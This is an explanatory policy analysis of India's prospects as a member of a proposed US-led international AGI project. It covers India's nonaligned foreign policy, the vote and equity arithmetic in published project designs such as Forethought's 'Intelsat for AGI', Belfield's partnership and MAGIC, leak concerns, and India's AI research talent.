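# India as a nonaligned prospective member of a US-led AGI coalition

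## The proposal for an allied AGI project and India's foreign policy tradition

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that could do almost any work a person can do. Several authors have proposed that the United States and a group of friendly governments build it in one joint programme. These proposals raise the question of whether India, which has avoided collective defence pacts since it became independent in 1947, could join a US-led AGI project. But India holds a defence status that the United States created for it, belongs to the Quad with the United States, Japan and Australia, and in February 2026 joined Pax Silica, the US-led coalition on AI supply chains.

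As of December 2026, no allied AGI project exists. Papers have proposed such a project, and one includes a draft treaty, but no government has adopted any of the proposals.

### What the project would build

One of the more concrete proposals is *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), a note from Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI. The note defines AGI as a system, or collection of systems, that can do essentially every economically useful task people can do, at lower cost than the people who do it now, however expert they are. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025), a report on what might follow if the US government took direct control of AGI development, instead defines AGI as AI that matches or exceeds human capabilities in all cognitive areas. A system that could do all desk work at ten times the cost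 of hiring people would meet the second definition but not the first. Read literally, only the first definition covers physical work such as plumbing.

The definition of AGI could matter legally. Forethought's draft treaty sets up an interim arrangement, and members would have to agree on a definitive one within five years of AGI or by 2045, whichever came sooner. If necessary, an expert committee would decide whether AGI had arrived.

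A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models at a given time. Training produces its weights, the numbers that make up the model, and anyone who has them can run the model even without its maker's permission. Training and running a model both take computing power, or "compute", which requires very large numbers of specialised chips, data centres to house them and electricity to power them. A Forethought author projects from current trends that the largest training run will cost $1 trillion by the end of the decade.

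Governments treat advanced AI as strategic partly because a model that finds security holes for a defender can also find them for an attacker. President Trump's Executive Order 14409 of 2 June 2026 is based on that worry. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the order sets up a voluntary process in which companies give the government 30 days to examine a new model before they release it to other trusted partners. Agencies are to use classified tests of cyber capabilities to decide which models qualify. The order left the term "covered frontier model" undefined and gave the agencies until 1 August to define it. The Congressional Research Service, which advises Congress, compared this treatment with the way governments already handle sensors, lasers and avionics, which have both civilian and military uses and fall under the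 Wassenaar Arrangement on export controls.

The case for a joint AGI project assumes that AGI is possible soon and would matter enormously to whoever has it first. Forethought argues that countries that knew AGI was close would also know they risked "total disempowerment" if someone else got there first, and would behave quite differently from how they do now. This is a conjecture about a situation no government has been in, whereas the Congressional Research Service's evidence concerns cyber tools that already exist.

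Forethought's author expects an international project to constrain any single country's power more than a purely American government project would, to look more legitimate, and perhaps to hold a larger lead over competitors because its members pool their resources. The author also expects more bureaucracy and more actors, which could make secrets harder to keep. That concern applies to every additional member, including India. The author supports the idea only tentatively and calls the note work in progress. Its model is Intelsat, the satellite communications body that grew out of an American-led effort in the 1960s. An earlier Forethought study, *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance*, compared Intelsat with two better-known models, the Manhattan Project and the European physics laboratory CERN. It did not claim that Intelsat was clearly better than either, or that a multilateral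 AGI project was the right approach.

An American offer of cooperation on "Super Intelligence" is now an offer of cooperation on AI in general, and the phrase does not promise a joint AGI project. On 29 September 2026 Trump signed an order, the White House's *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026), telling federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" or "SI" in place of "artificial intelligence" in their letters, reports, websites and policy documents. In the AI field, as Business Today noted in *'AI is like fake news'*, superintelligence usually means a theoretical system that surpasses people in every domain, a stage beyond AGI. But the order's full text, which the Hindustan Times printed in *Donald Trump issues order ‘inaugurating era of Super Intelligence’*, gives SI the meaning that AI already has in the US Code: a machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations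 or decisions towards objectives that people set. That definition is broad enough to include a spam filter. Trump gave his science adviser 60 days, until 28 November, to propose a new legal definition, but the old one stands until Congress or a further presidential action replaces it.

### From nonalignment to multialignment

India's reluctance to join blocs predates its independence. In March 1947, a few months before independence, it hosted the first Asian Relations Conference, with delegations from China, Indonesia, Egypt, Australia and many of the Soviet republics. *India's Future Strategic Choices*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), traces today's policy back to that meeting. Jawaharlal Nehru, soon to be the first prime minister, argued there that European domination had cut the countries of Asia off from one another. Indian leaders concluded from this that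 newly free states should align with neither their former rulers nor those rulers' adversaries. India co-organised the Bandung Conference of 1955, where dozens of nations supported self-determination, and the first meeting of the Non-Aligned Movement in 1961.

Scholars of Indian policy warn against confusing nonalignment with neutrality. In *India and Security Norms in the Liberal International Order*, a 2026 policy brief for the Council on Foreign Relations, the Oxford scholar Kate Sullivan de Estrada defines nonalignment as an aspiration to reduce tensions, promote the peaceful resolution of conflicts, and keep foreign and security policy independent. India supported the United Nations but rejected defence through alliances, which it saw as an extension of great-power rivalry. The former central banker R. Gurumurthy argues in *India's Foreign Policy* that India also had a domestic reason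 for nonalignment, because a new state needed to concentrate on nation-building.

In 1971 India signed a Treaty of Peace, Friendship and Cooperation with the Soviet Union, which Gurumurthy takes as proof that strategic interests could come before keeping an equal distance from both superpowers. Later that year, near the end of India's war with Pakistan, the United States sent the aircraft carrier USS *Enterprise* into the Bay of Bengal. Sullivan de Estrada writes that the deployment deepened New Delhi's mistrust of Washington, strengthened its ties with Moscow and led to an estrangement that lasted until the end of the Cold War. In 2021, after India objected to a US naval operation inside its exclusive economic zone, an Indian politician was still writing about "American perfidy" in 1971.

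India's turn to the United States began with its 1998 nuclear tests, which openly challenged the existing nuclear order. India then sought to present itself as a responsible nuclear power. It promised to hold no more tests and to pass no nuclear technology to states without the bomb, brought its export laws into line with international standards, and declared that it would not use nuclear weapons first. In Sullivan de Estrada's account, the civil nuclear agreement that the two governments negotiated between 2005 and 2008 paved the way for closer strategic ties. Tekwani and Sampath write in *India's Rise in the Indo-Pacific* that every American president since Bill Clinton has strengthened the relationship, though the 2025 quarrel over tariffs, Russian oil and visas makes that claim harder to defend.

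The vocabulary changed over the same decades. Indian officials now speak of strategic autonomy, meaning that India keeps its decisions free from any bloc or patron, and the ruling Bharatiya Janata Party (BJP) calls its method "multialignment". CSIS argues that India's goal has stayed the same since Nehru and only its method has changed. India kept its distance from rival powers under Nehru, whereas under Modi it partners with several of them at once.

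India's memberships look contradictory from outside. It belongs to the Quad with the United States, and also to BRICS and the Shanghai Cooperation Organisation, both of which include China and Russia. BRICS leaders met in New Delhi on 12 September 2026, and about nine weeks later Modi joined Trump at a Quad summit in Manila. India is friendly with Israel and also supports Palestinian statehood. Gurumurthy asks whether this is dexterity or overextension, and warns that balancing competing interests is not the same as being able to shape the world.

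India's balancing among the major powers is also uneven. India still relies on Russian military equipment and has ignored restrictions on Russian crude oil, but CSIS finds little strategic overlap between the worldviews of Delhi and Moscow. India's diaspora, trade and investment partners are largely in the United States, Europe, Japan, South Korea and other Western-oriented countries. Tekwani and Sampath describe India as balancing Washington, Moscow and Beijing without entering any exclusive camp, a description that fits its diplomacy better than its economic ties.

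S. Jaishankar, the external affairs minister, openly defends the practice. Speaking in New York in September 2026, he recalled a time when Americans disliked India having "too many options" and wanted it to concentrate on Washington, though America kept its own options open. "Today that pretence has dropped," he said, according to the Hindustan Times in *‘Everybody’s dealing with everybody’*. He said Washington was now doing what India had long practised in its dealings with China, Russia, Ukraine and Europe. A few weeks later in New Delhi, as Shukla (2026) reported in *'Global Order Shifting Towards Multipolarity, India Must Engage All Powers'*, he called the United States one of India's principal strategic partners and its largest trade account. He also argued that progress with one major power can help India with the others. On that view, a deal with Washington is worth more to India if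 it maintains its other relationships.

A change of government in Delhi would probably not end India's avoidance of alliances. According to CSIS, the domestic debate is about how India should engage with the world, and the elite widely agrees that it should be assertive. In its 2024 manifesto, the opposition Congress party called for a harder line on China and a return to a more traditional foreign policy, with less of Modi's embrace of Israel. Nothing in CSIS's summary of the manifesto suggests that the party wants alliances. However, the BJP has governed without a majority of its own since 2024, and CSIS warns against assuming that Indian foreign policy will remain as consistent as it has been.

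### What India has with the United States, and what it lacks

In 2016 the United States made India a Major Defense Partner, a status that eases defence trade without creating an alliance. This status and a set of agreements on logistics, secure communications and geospatial data have made it easier for the two countries' armed forces and defence industries to work together. Their foreign and defence ministers also meet in a "2+2" dialogue established in 2017.

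The United States and its treaty allies, including the other NATO members, Japan, South Korea and Australia, have made binding promises of mutual defence. India has no such treaty with the United States, and Sullivan de Estrada calls it "manifestly not an ally". Nor does India belong to the Five Eyes, the intelligence-sharing arrangement of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. This may matter as much for AGI as the missing treaty, because Forethought includes the Five Eyes countries among the founders of its proposed project on the ground that they already have arrangements for sharing sensitive information.

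The Quad is India's closest link to the American alliance system. Officials from the four countries first met in Manila in 2007, let the dialogue lapse, and resumed it there in 2017. Alliance treaties and long experience of defence integration connect the other three members. India lacks these ties and treats the Quad as a flexible platform for work on technology, capacity-building and regional security.

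The Quad leaders' summit in Manila on 17 November 2026, the first in more than two years, is a fair example of what the Quad produces. The White House's *Quad Leaders’ Summit Joint Press Release* (2026) lists Trump, Modi, Anthony Albanese of Australia and Sanae Takaichi of Japan. The Hindustan Times article *Quad leaders unveil initiatives to boost Indo-Pacific trade, connectivity; oppose coercion* reports that the four agreed to share more maritime surveillance, to extend their work on undersea cables from telecommunications to energy, and to hold a business forum in Mumbai in early 2027. Their maritime patrol aircraft will exercise together at Guam in March 2027, for the first time under the Quad's name. The leaders opposed economic coercion without naming China.

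Trump said that the four Quad countries were investing more than $85 million in an accelerator to widen access to trusted AI across the region, NDTV reported in *In Manila, PM Modi And Trump Give Quad New Strategic Direction*. The money pays for the spread and use of AI systems and for technical assistance, not for building a frontier model. The sum is less than a ten-thousandth of the trillion dollars that Forethought projects for a single training run. Even this investment depends on Trump's interest, and ETV Bharat's *Quad To Hold Miliary Exercise, Deepen Business Links* (2026) found no certainty that the Quad would be among his priorities. His next engagements that week were a summit hosted by Xi Jinping, who objects to the Quad as an attempt to encircle China, and a three-way meeting with the leaders of China and Russia.

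Sullivan de Estrada finds that India belongs neither to an alliance, which is a formal institution, nor to a security community, a group of states with so much shared identity and trust that force between them becomes unthinkable. India agrees with the United States about the challenge from China but does not call China an adversary, partly to avoid provoking Beijing. It abstained on United Nations resolutions over Russia's invasion of Ukraine and imposed no sanctions. When the United States and Israel went to war with Iran in 2026, it called for restraint. Washington was similarly reserved during India's clash with Pakistan in May 2025, when it pressed for de-escalation and did not explicitly back India.

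Her most concrete example is the Red Sea. India expanded its naval presence there and in the Arabian Sea when shipping came under threat, and its warships operated in parallel with the US-led Operation Prosperity Guardian without formally joining it. It is harder to see how India could contribute to a single training run in this way.

Sullivan de Estrada adds that the order India might align with is unsettled because the Trump administration has questioned its NATO commitments, which complicates the choice for traditional allies as well as for India. She still expects US–India security cooperation to deepen in practical ways, but sees India's resistance to binding commitments, particularly hierarchical ones, as the constraint. Forethought's design is both binding and hierarchical, since members would give up frontier training outside the project and founders would hold rights over major decisions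 that later members lack.

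## The places a country could hold in the published project designs

No published design for a joint AGI project names India as a member, but some have rules specific enough to work out where India would stand. The most specific are in the 2026 Forethought note, which calls its scheme "Intelsat for AGI" and warns that many of the details are probably wrong.

### Intelsat for AGI

The scheme starts with nine founding members: the Five Eyes countries, plus the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany, which are included because they are essential to the supply chain for advanced chips. India is in neither group. Importance to the chip industry does not guarantee a founding seat, since the author leaves out Taiwan to raise the chance that China will take part. The author admits that the list is "unrepresentative and unjust to most of the world's population" but defends it as possibly the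 only feasible way to get any international control over AGI.

The list leaves some room for other countries. The note's main text gives the four chip countries as examples, and it describes a scenario in which a small group of democracies forms a coalition first, strikes a deal with Washington, and only then invites everyone else. India is a democracy and could in principle join that early group, but it would need something to bargain with. The note lists threats that might get the United States to negotiate. One of them, refusing to supply chip-making equipment, is no use to India, but India could bar its citizens from working on American AI projects and close its market to AI products.

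Besides votes, founding countries would have safeguards meant to stop the United States from seizing the project once it had built AGI. Half of the project's computing power would be in the United States and half in other founding countries, with kill switches that the leaders of every founding country could use. If the engineering allows it, each founder would also hold a piece of the encrypted model weights, and nobody could decrypt them unless two thirds of the founders agreed. As a non-founder, India would have none of these safeguards, however much equity it bought.

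India could still join as a non-founding member by buying equity and accepting the project's rules. Under the draft treaty, this option is open to every non-founding country, including China, and to companies worth more than $1 trillion, so India and China could end up on the same board. Keeping a willing buyer out would take a two-thirds vote, so India would be admitted by default. Members could contribute services or products as well as money, which might suit India better than paying entirely in cash.

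A member country would receive a share of the profits in proportion to its investment, some influence over decisions, and the right to buy frontier chips such as Nvidia's H100 or better. American export rules currently govern access to these chips, so the right to buy them could be valuable to India. The draft sets no minimum purchase. A country with more than 1% of the investment would also get a seat on the board of governors.

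In return, members would need the project's approval for any training run above 10^27 FLOP (arithmetic operations), and would have to accept oversight to verify that the new model was not gaining the ability to meaningfully automate AI research. The project could change the threshold as algorithms improved. Below it, an Indian company could train a language model or a medical model without asking for approval.

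The limit would still apply to India if it stayed out. A non-member is "in good standing" only if it has verifiably not tried to train above the threshold without permission. Such a country could trade freely in AI products and pay to use some of the project's models over the internet. It would also get a small free share of the equity and a promise that members would not use AI to violate its sovereignty, but not the right to buy frontier chips. The project would shut other non-members out of all AI-related trade.

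Good standing also requires that a country has not carried out cyberattacks "or other aggressive action" against a member. This could be a problem for India because Pakistan could buy equity like any other country, and the draft does not distinguish aggression from retaliation. If it did buy equity, then after a clash like the one in May 2025 the project's members would have to vote on whether India still qualified, and India, as a non-member, might not have a vote.

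### What India's votes would be worth

The project would allocate votes by equity. The United States would hold 52%, the eight other founders 15% between them, and countries in good standing 10%. The project would sell the remaining 23% in stages to later members and companies.

Half of the 10% is divided equally among countries and half by population. The note gives no figure for India, but under this formula India's free share comes to roughly 1% of the equity. India has about 18% of the world's people, which gives it 0.9%, and the equal split among some 190 countries adds about 0.03%. If China were not in good standing, India's total would rise to about 1.1%.

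Ordinary decisions need a simple majority, which the United States has by itself. Major decisions, which need two thirds, include which company develops the model, what limits to put on its values, when to deploy it, when to release its weights, and whether a country is in good standing. The founders together hold 67%, just over the two thirds needed. Even if India bought the entire 23% on sale, it could not block a decision on which the founders agreed.

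India's votes would start to matter only when the founders disagreed. If the eight smaller founders split their 15% equally, each would have just under 1.9%. If all equity, including the free shares, carried votes and one of these founders opposed a decision, the other founders would have about 65.1% and would need another 1.5 points, more than India's free 1%.

A purchase would change that, but the note's main text and appendix differ on how much. The main text also requires two thirds of the founders (six of the nine) to agree to a major decision, while the draft treaty in the appendix has no such rule.

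| India buys | India's total share | Cost, if shares are priced at a $1 trillion training run | Opposing founders India could make up for, draft treaty | Opposing founders India could make up for, main text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | about 1% | none | 0 | 0 |
| 5% | about 6% | $50 billion | 3 | 3 |
| 10% | about 11% | $100 billion | 6 | 3 |

With an extra 5%, India could make up for the votes of three opposing founders under either version. If India had 10%, it could pass a major decision under the draft treaty together with the United States and only two other founders. Under the main text, the second 5% would not help India in this way, because a fourth opposing founder would defeat the proposal however India voted.

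The other buyers also matter, because companies can own equity but cannot vote. Suppose India bought 5%, companies bought the other 18%, and the project counted only the shares that carry votes. The United States and India would together have about 71% of the vote, which under the draft treaty is enough to make a major decision without any other founder. If companies bought all 23%, the United States alone would have 67.5%. Allied founders would probably insist on the main text's version because it stops the United States from outvoting them, with or without a large newcomer's help.

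All of this assumes that India joins. The draft treaty lists influence over decisions among the benefits of membership, so the free share given to a country that stayed outside may carry no votes.

On these numbers, a small stake would suit India best. Any equity brings the right to buy chips, and a little over 1% of the investment, perhaps $10 billion, brings a seat on the board. A larger stake would mainly bring a larger share of the profits, along with votes that matter only when the founders disagree. The profits could still be a good reason to buy more, because even 1% of the project would be worth an enormous amount if AGI did most of the world's work.

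India might also accept a weak position if it expected the terms to improve, as they did in the original Intelsat. According to Forethought's 2025 study of Intelsat, the United States began in 1964 with 60.1% of the votes, and the rules capped the combined votes of newcomers at 17%. The United States kept developing countries out of the negotiations, partly because it expected them to want one vote per country. By 1973, new agreements had capped the US share at 40% and created an assembly in which each country had one vote.

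But everyone in the 1960s expected the American lead in satellites to shrink, and Washington was willing to trade later influence for early control. The study notes that the United States might refuse such a trade if its lead in AI were growing. Under the draft treaty, the renegotiation could come as late as five years after AGI, when the United States might need the other members less than ever.

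### Two earlier designs

Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, proposed a US-led partnership of allied governments and companies such as Nvidia, Microsoft and OpenAI. The allies are liberal democracies "such as" Britain and the EU countries in NATO, Japan, South Korea, Taiwan, Canada and Australia. India is not listed, although the wording leaves room for other countries.

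Belfield's model is the US-led programme that developed the F-35 fighter. Partner countries joined in one of three tiers, which differed in how much money a partner put in, how much technology it received, whether its firms could bid for subcontracts, and how soon it got access. Belfield does not assign countries to tiers for AI. By analogy, India might pay a modest sum and get later access to less technology. However, the F-35 partners on Belfield's list (Britain, Canada, Australia, the Netherlands, Denmark and Norway) were all American treaty allies, so the programme is a precedent for giving allies unequal terms, but not for admitting a country outside the alliance system.

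Partners would have no votes. Belfield considers consensus, one vote per state, and voting weighted by contributions, but thinks each risks gridlock or the United States being outvoted. More likely, the United States would decide after notifying or consulting its partners, who could object and, if they objected strongly enough, leave. India would have only slightly less influence than under the Forethought scheme, where a 6% stake would seldom decide anything.

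Belfield's proposal might give India more access to the models. The partnership could send the finished weights to a licensed company or public agency in each participating country, under monitoring, much as an enrichment plant ships low-enriched uranium to power stations. The licensee could then adapt the model and sell access to it domestically. An Indian licensee would hold a complete working model, which no non-founding member of Intelsat for AGI would have. The partnership would also buy the newest chips first and pass the previous generation on to its members.

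In a footnote, Belfield thinks countries in the Global South may have something to trade, because companies train models on data that the whole world contributes to. Belfield compares this to the Convention on Biological Diversity, under which poorer countries grant access to their genetic resources in return for a share of the benefits, but leaves open how much bargaining power the data would give these countries.

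Of the published designs, *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* by Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023) has the most open membership. MAGIC would be the only institution in the world allowed to develop advanced AI, working in one highly secure facility while its members enforced a ban everywhere else. Any state could sign the treaty, and the signatories would share the benefits equitably, so India would have the same formal standing as Germany or Japan.

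Signing would not necessarily give India a role in the laboratory. Hausenloy and colleagues want many countries to join the ban but, to protect secrets, only a few to take part in the most advanced research. They would choose scientists for their expertise, after security checks, and seek international representation where possible. Indian researchers might therefore work at MAGIC even if the Indian government had little say over what they built.

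The MAGIC paper suggested a threshold of 10^24 FLOP for the ban, a thousandth of the limit in Intelsat for AGI. By Belfield's figures, OpenAI had already used about twenty times that much to train GPT-4, so a ban at that level would forbid training the kinds of models that companies now sell. The paper sets aside the question of whether governments would ever agree to a ban.

### The security objection

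The main objection to any joint project is that more members mean more ways for secrets to leak. Belfield writes that this debate keeps returning to Klaus Fuchs, a German refugee with British citizenship who spied on the Manhattan Project for the Soviet Union. An American official could reasonably ask why the United States should take that risk with a technology that might change the balance of power.

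Belfield replies that the United States already shares very sensitive intelligence with its NATO partners, and more still with the Five Eyes, and that these countries have shown they can protect it. The project could also keep its computers in the United States, guarded by American security agencies. When a reader of the Intelsat study raised the same objection online, Forethought answered that membership could stay small, members could share some information without sharing complete weights, and the rules could require strong security from contractors and member governments. It added that a country inside the project has less reason to build, and perhaps publish, its own frontier model.

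This reply works better for treaty allies than for India, which lacks the long record of shared secrets on which Belfield relies. A small membership would most likely exclude it. The point about incentives supports including India, because a large country with many engineers could do more damage to the project's monopoly from outside than a small one could. A non-founding place would partly address both concerns. India would accept the training limit and get chips and profits, but would never hold a piece of the weights.

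Staffing is the harder problem because, as Belfield notes, many secure government facilities require staff to be citizens, and some require them to have been born in the country. If the project adopted such rules, India could be a paying member while its engineers were barred from working in the project's facilities.

### A project without the United States

India could also look for a place in a project that the United States does not lead. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025) proposes that a group of "bridge powers" build frontier AI together. These are countries with significant AI talent, data and computing infrastructure, but not enough to stay at the frontier alone. The definition excludes the United States and China.

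India seems to fit the definition, but the memo mentions it only in the affiliation of one of its 29 authors, K. VijayRaghavan, a former Principal Scientific Adviser to the Indian government. His signature suggests that at least one person who knows how New Delhi makes science policy is interested in the idea, but it doesn't commit the government to anything.

Most of the memo's evidence on computing concerns Europe. It cites a German supercomputer with 24,000 specialised chips and five planned EU "gigafactories", each of which should have more than 100,000 by 2027. Its chart for October 2025 lists the equivalent of 1,079,000 H100 chips for the United States, 231,000 for China and 79,000 for the other G7 countries together, but has no figure for India.

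Abecassis and colleagues report that 87 of the 100 most-cited machine-learning researchers either come from outside the United States and China or work outside them. This count is broad enough to include an Indian-born scientist who has spent twenty years in California, so it is weaker evidence of available talent than it looks. The partnership would have to persuade many of these people to leave the places where the best-equipped laboratories are.

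The memo's loose membership terms would let countries take part at different levels, from founding member to research partner, and contribute money, computing power, data or talent. Their rights to use the models would depend on what they contributed. The memo doesn't allocate votes, and the founders would settle the rules. India's rank would therefore depend on whether it took part in the founding. A country that could offer engineers and data but few chips would have a better case here than in a scheme that chooses its founders for their chip industries or intelligence ties.

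The memo's argument is also close to India's own thinking. Abecassis and colleagues warn that relying on American or Chinese models lets a foreign power copy a country's data, restrict its access or cut it off, while a country that avoids those models risks falling behind. They want to avoid both outcomes by sharing the work, and they say flexible membership should preserve the core members' "strategic autonomy", the same phrase Indian officials use for their foreign policy.

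This memo and the Forethought note differ most on cost. Abecassis and colleagues project that the leading training run will cost $6.6 billion in 2028, after growing 2.4-fold a year. If that growth continued, a run in 2030 would cost about $38 billion, against the $1 trillion that the Forethought note forecasts by the end of the decade. A 5% share of one run would cost India about $2 billion instead of $50 billion. Abecassis and colleagues urge caution about their figures. Their cost for a run includes electricity and a share of the price of the hardware, but not staff, and they expect the whole computing cluster to cost $20.6 billion to build in 2028. But the price of an Indian stake in any of these projects depends far more on which forecast is right than on whether India buys 5% or 10%.

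*Can mid-sized economies come together to build frontier AI?*, a shorter article based on the memo, describes federated learning, in which computing centres in different countries train one model together while each keeps its own data at home. This might appeal to a country with strict rules on where data may go. A French agency and the University of Bristol are working on the technique. Belfield cites an experiment in which a small model took 1.7 to 2.3 times as long to train this way, and nobody has shown how much longer a frontier model would take.

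A partnership without the United States would still need American technology. Abecassis and colleagues assume that members can keep buying advanced chips, many of which come from American companies, so Washington could slow the project by blocking sales. Belfield doubts that American allies would go through with a rival project, since Japan and South Korea depend on the United States for defence against China. India would feel that pressure less, because it has no American defence guarantee to lose.

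## India's AI engineers and researchers

An AGI project would need people as well as chips and money, and people are India's most obvious potential contribution. In *The Dawn of Pivotal Powers in Artificial Intelligence*, Jagtiani and Kausch (2024) called human talent and data India's core strengths and reported that the number of Indians with AI skills had grown 14-fold in seven years. But "AI skills" can cover work as different as inventing a better way to train a model and connecting a chatbot to a hospital's booking system.

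*The Missing Pieces in India's AI Puzzle* (2025), by Anirudh Suri, a venture investor and a scholar with the think tank Carnegie India, divides AI workers into a small group that does cutting-edge research, a larger group that adapts models to particular industries, and a very large group of software engineers who install the results inside companies. In *India's AI Moment?* (2026), a podcast in which he and Vaishnav discussed the paper, Suri said that India has plenty of the software engineers, some of the adapters and few of the researchers. He also warned against counting researchers of Indian origin in California as part of India's talent.

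The adapters work in Indian IT services firms, start-ups and "global capability centres", the engineering offices that large foreign companies run in India. These centres have multiplied over the last few years. They give India experience of working inside foreign companies, but they slightly weaken its bargaining position, because an American company can already employ engineers in Bangalore without an agreement between governments.

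### What the figures count

Most of the current figures come from the *AI Index Report 2026*, an annual survey by Stanford University's institute for human-centred AI (HAI). An older count of conference papers, by the AI accelerator Change Engine, appears in Outlook Business' *India Ranks 14th in the World, Below USA, China in AI Research*. India does well on the broad measures but badly on the selective ones.

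| Measure | India | United States | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| How often LinkedIn members list AI skills, relative to the world average, 2015–25 | 3.0 | 2.0 | Stanford HAI |
| Share of all AI papers, 2024 | 7.6% | 7.3% | Stanford HAI |
| Share of AI projects with at least 10 stars (users' bookmarks) on the code-sharing site GitHub, 2025 | 5.2% | 31.7% | Stanford HAI |
| Leading AI authors and inventors, 2025 | 50,460 | 220,520 | Stanford HAI |
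| Those of them with a doctorate | about 9,300 | about 92,600 | calculated from Stanford HAI |
| Share of papers at ten leading AI conferences, 2018–23 | 1.4% | 30.4% | Outlook Business |
| Number of the 100 most-cited AI papers, 2024 | 4 | 46 | Stanford HAI |

The LinkedIn figure, on which India leads the world, is weak evidence of engineering ability. Members write their own profiles, and according to The Secretariat's *India Races Ahead In AI Talent, But Public Trust Is Slipping*, LinkedIn counts people as AI talent if they have listed AI skills or worked in AI. Stanford HAI separates AI engineering skills (building and deploying systems) from AI literacy (familiarity with AI tools). Literacy is growing faster in both India and the United States.

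Indian institutions published slightly more AI papers than American ones in 2024, though the database used for that count could not assign 39% of papers to any country. Papers at the ten leading conferences are a better guide to research that specialists take seriously, and India's share of those was about a fifth of its share of AI papers overall. The conference count stops in 2023, so it may miss recent improvement.

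The count of authors and inventors comes from the data company Zeki, which identifies people by their research, datasets and models. The count does not cover China. India ranks second, just ahead of Germany, but only 18.5% of the Indians counted hold a doctorate, compared with 42% of the Americans. Among people with doctorates, India ranks fifth, behind the United States, Britain, Germany and Canada. A doctorate is a reasonable sign of research training, though some excellent AI researchers do not have one.

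India's software engineers are harder to count. The Biden White House's *AI Talent Report* (January 2025) found that India produces more graduates with AI-relevant bachelor's degrees than the United States, and that China produces more than the United States at both bachelor's and doctoral level. The OECD's international data on computing graduates omit India.

### Where Indian-trained researchers work

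The clearest evidence on where India's best researchers go is several years old. According to Carnegie Endowment (2025), the Paulson Institute, a Chicago think tank, sampled 675 researchers with papers accepted at NeurIPS 2019, perhaps the field's top conference. It recorded where each worked and where each took a first degree, a rough proxy for origin. According to ThePrint's *12 per cent of elite AI researchers come from India*, 12% of the "elite" group had taken their first degree in India, more than in any other country except the United States, but almost none of them worked in India.

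India's share has probably slipped since. *The Global AI Talent Tracker 2.0*, MacroPolo's 2023 update, found a relative decline in researchers from India. People of American and Chinese origin made up 75% of top-tier researchers at US institutions, up from 58% in 2019, leaving a smaller share for everyone else. The Economist's 2025 figures, cited in City AM's *China overtakes UK in AI talent race*, show that half of the researchers presenting at NeurIPS had begun their careers in China, up from 29% in 2019. Suri still puts people of Indian origin at "something like 16%" of top-tier talent, but his figure and the 12% may cover different groups.

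Measured emigration is much smaller than these figures suggest. *India tops in AI hiring but trails in talent retention*, an article on last year's Stanford report, puts India's net loss in 2024 at about two AI professionals per 10,000 LinkedIn users. In Zeki's data for 2025, India had the largest net outflow of the 21 countries covered, at 16.9 people on a 12-month rolling average. If that means people per month, India lost about 200 in a year, or 0.4% of its pool.

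The two kinds of evidence probably differ because they cover people at different ages. A student who leaves Delhi at 22 for an American doctorate, and publishes a first paper from California, may never appear in the data as an AI researcher leaving India. If so, India loses many future researchers before they have done any research, but loses few established engineers.

This could be changing. Stanford HAI reports that the number of AI researchers and developers moving to the United States has fallen by 89% since 2017, and by 80% in the last year alone. These figures cover people from all countries. Non-residents earned 67% of the master's degrees and 55% of the doctorates in AI software that US institutions awarded in 2024. Stanford HAI expects fewer of these students because the federal government has revoked visas and discouraged foreign enrolment. Washington's 2025 fee on new H-1B work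 visas also makes it more expensive to hire graduates from abroad.

If more of India's best students stay in India, an American project will find it harder to recruit them without India's help. This is the best argument that India's bargaining power over talent will grow, but the argument depends on American immigration policy, which a later president could reverse.

### The case that India's research base is thin

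India spends 0.65% of its GDP on research and development, and Suri thinks it needs at least 2.5%. He accepts the criticism that India has produced nothing like the low-cost model with which the Chinese company DeepSeek surprised the industry. He says DeepSeek's success followed 10 to 20 years of Chinese investment in universities, research and bringing scientists home, whereas India began serious work on AI only in 2021 or 2022. Praas, Spanz and colleagues (2025) analysed every paper accepted at that year's NeurIPS conference and found that Beijing, Shanghai and San Francisco increasingly shape the most advanced research.

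Suri replies that India has begun to fix the problem. Some researchers have returned, and scientists at the Indian Institutes of Technology (IITs), the country's leading engineering universities, now get more money and attention. India has set up a national research foundation along the lines of America's National Science Foundation, and a 1 trillion rupee fund for research and development, part of which will go through venture capital firms. The start-up Sarvam released a language model in 2026 that won far more praise than its 2025 model. Joshi (2026), in *Early Lessons in the Pursuit of Sovereign AI*, also treats Sarvam as evidence that India can develop and use such models at home.

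Most of this is evidence of effort rather than results. Suri says that private companies have not raised their research spending enough, and that India may need another two or three years before it has a breakthrough like DeepSeek's. He invests in Indian technology companies, which gives him a reason to be optimistic, so his caution deserves some weight. Sarvam's work on smaller, more efficient models for Indian needs shows that an Indian team can train a useful model, but a joint AGI project would be much harder.

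India's thin research base would matter less in a joint project than if India were building AGI alone, because the project would supply chips and senior colleagues. The conference data suggest that people with Indian first degrees can do excellent research when they have both. It is harder to answer the objection that the United States already employs many of these people.

### What New Delhi could add

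A US-led project could hire an Indian-born researcher from an American laboratory without asking the Indian government. It would have even less reason to ask if the researcher had become an American citizen, because India does not allow dual citizenship and would have no legal claim on them. India's government therefore has to offer help with people whom American recruiters cannot easily hire or vet.

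India could help with security clearances for its engineers and researchers. Vetting someone who grew up in Pune requires checking Indian police, university and family records, which Indian agencies could do faster and more thoroughly than American ones. But this would be of little use if the project admitted only citizens of the host country, as many secure sites do. In that case, India would first have to persuade the project to relax the rule for Indian nationals, perhaps for less sensitive work.

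New Delhi could also allow or forbid its citizens to work on American AI projects. A ban, which the Forethought note suggests countries might impose, would be easiest to enforce on scientists at Indian public institutions, who depend on the government for their jobs. It would be hard to enforce on an engineer in San Francisco, and it would give that engineer a good reason to apply for American citizenship. Promising to let public scientists join secret work seems more useful to both sides than threatening to keep emigrants out of it.

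India's universities may matter more in the long run. India and the project could agree on joint doctorates and start security checks while students were still at an IIT, which would give the project a supply of cleared researchers that did not depend on each year's visa rules. Suri would like a large share of Indian-origin talent either to live in India or to work on AI in India from abroad, so in return New Delhi would probably ask for a laboratory at home or a right for researchers to return. However, a laboratory in India would revive the worry about leaks that makes some Americans reluctant to add any members.

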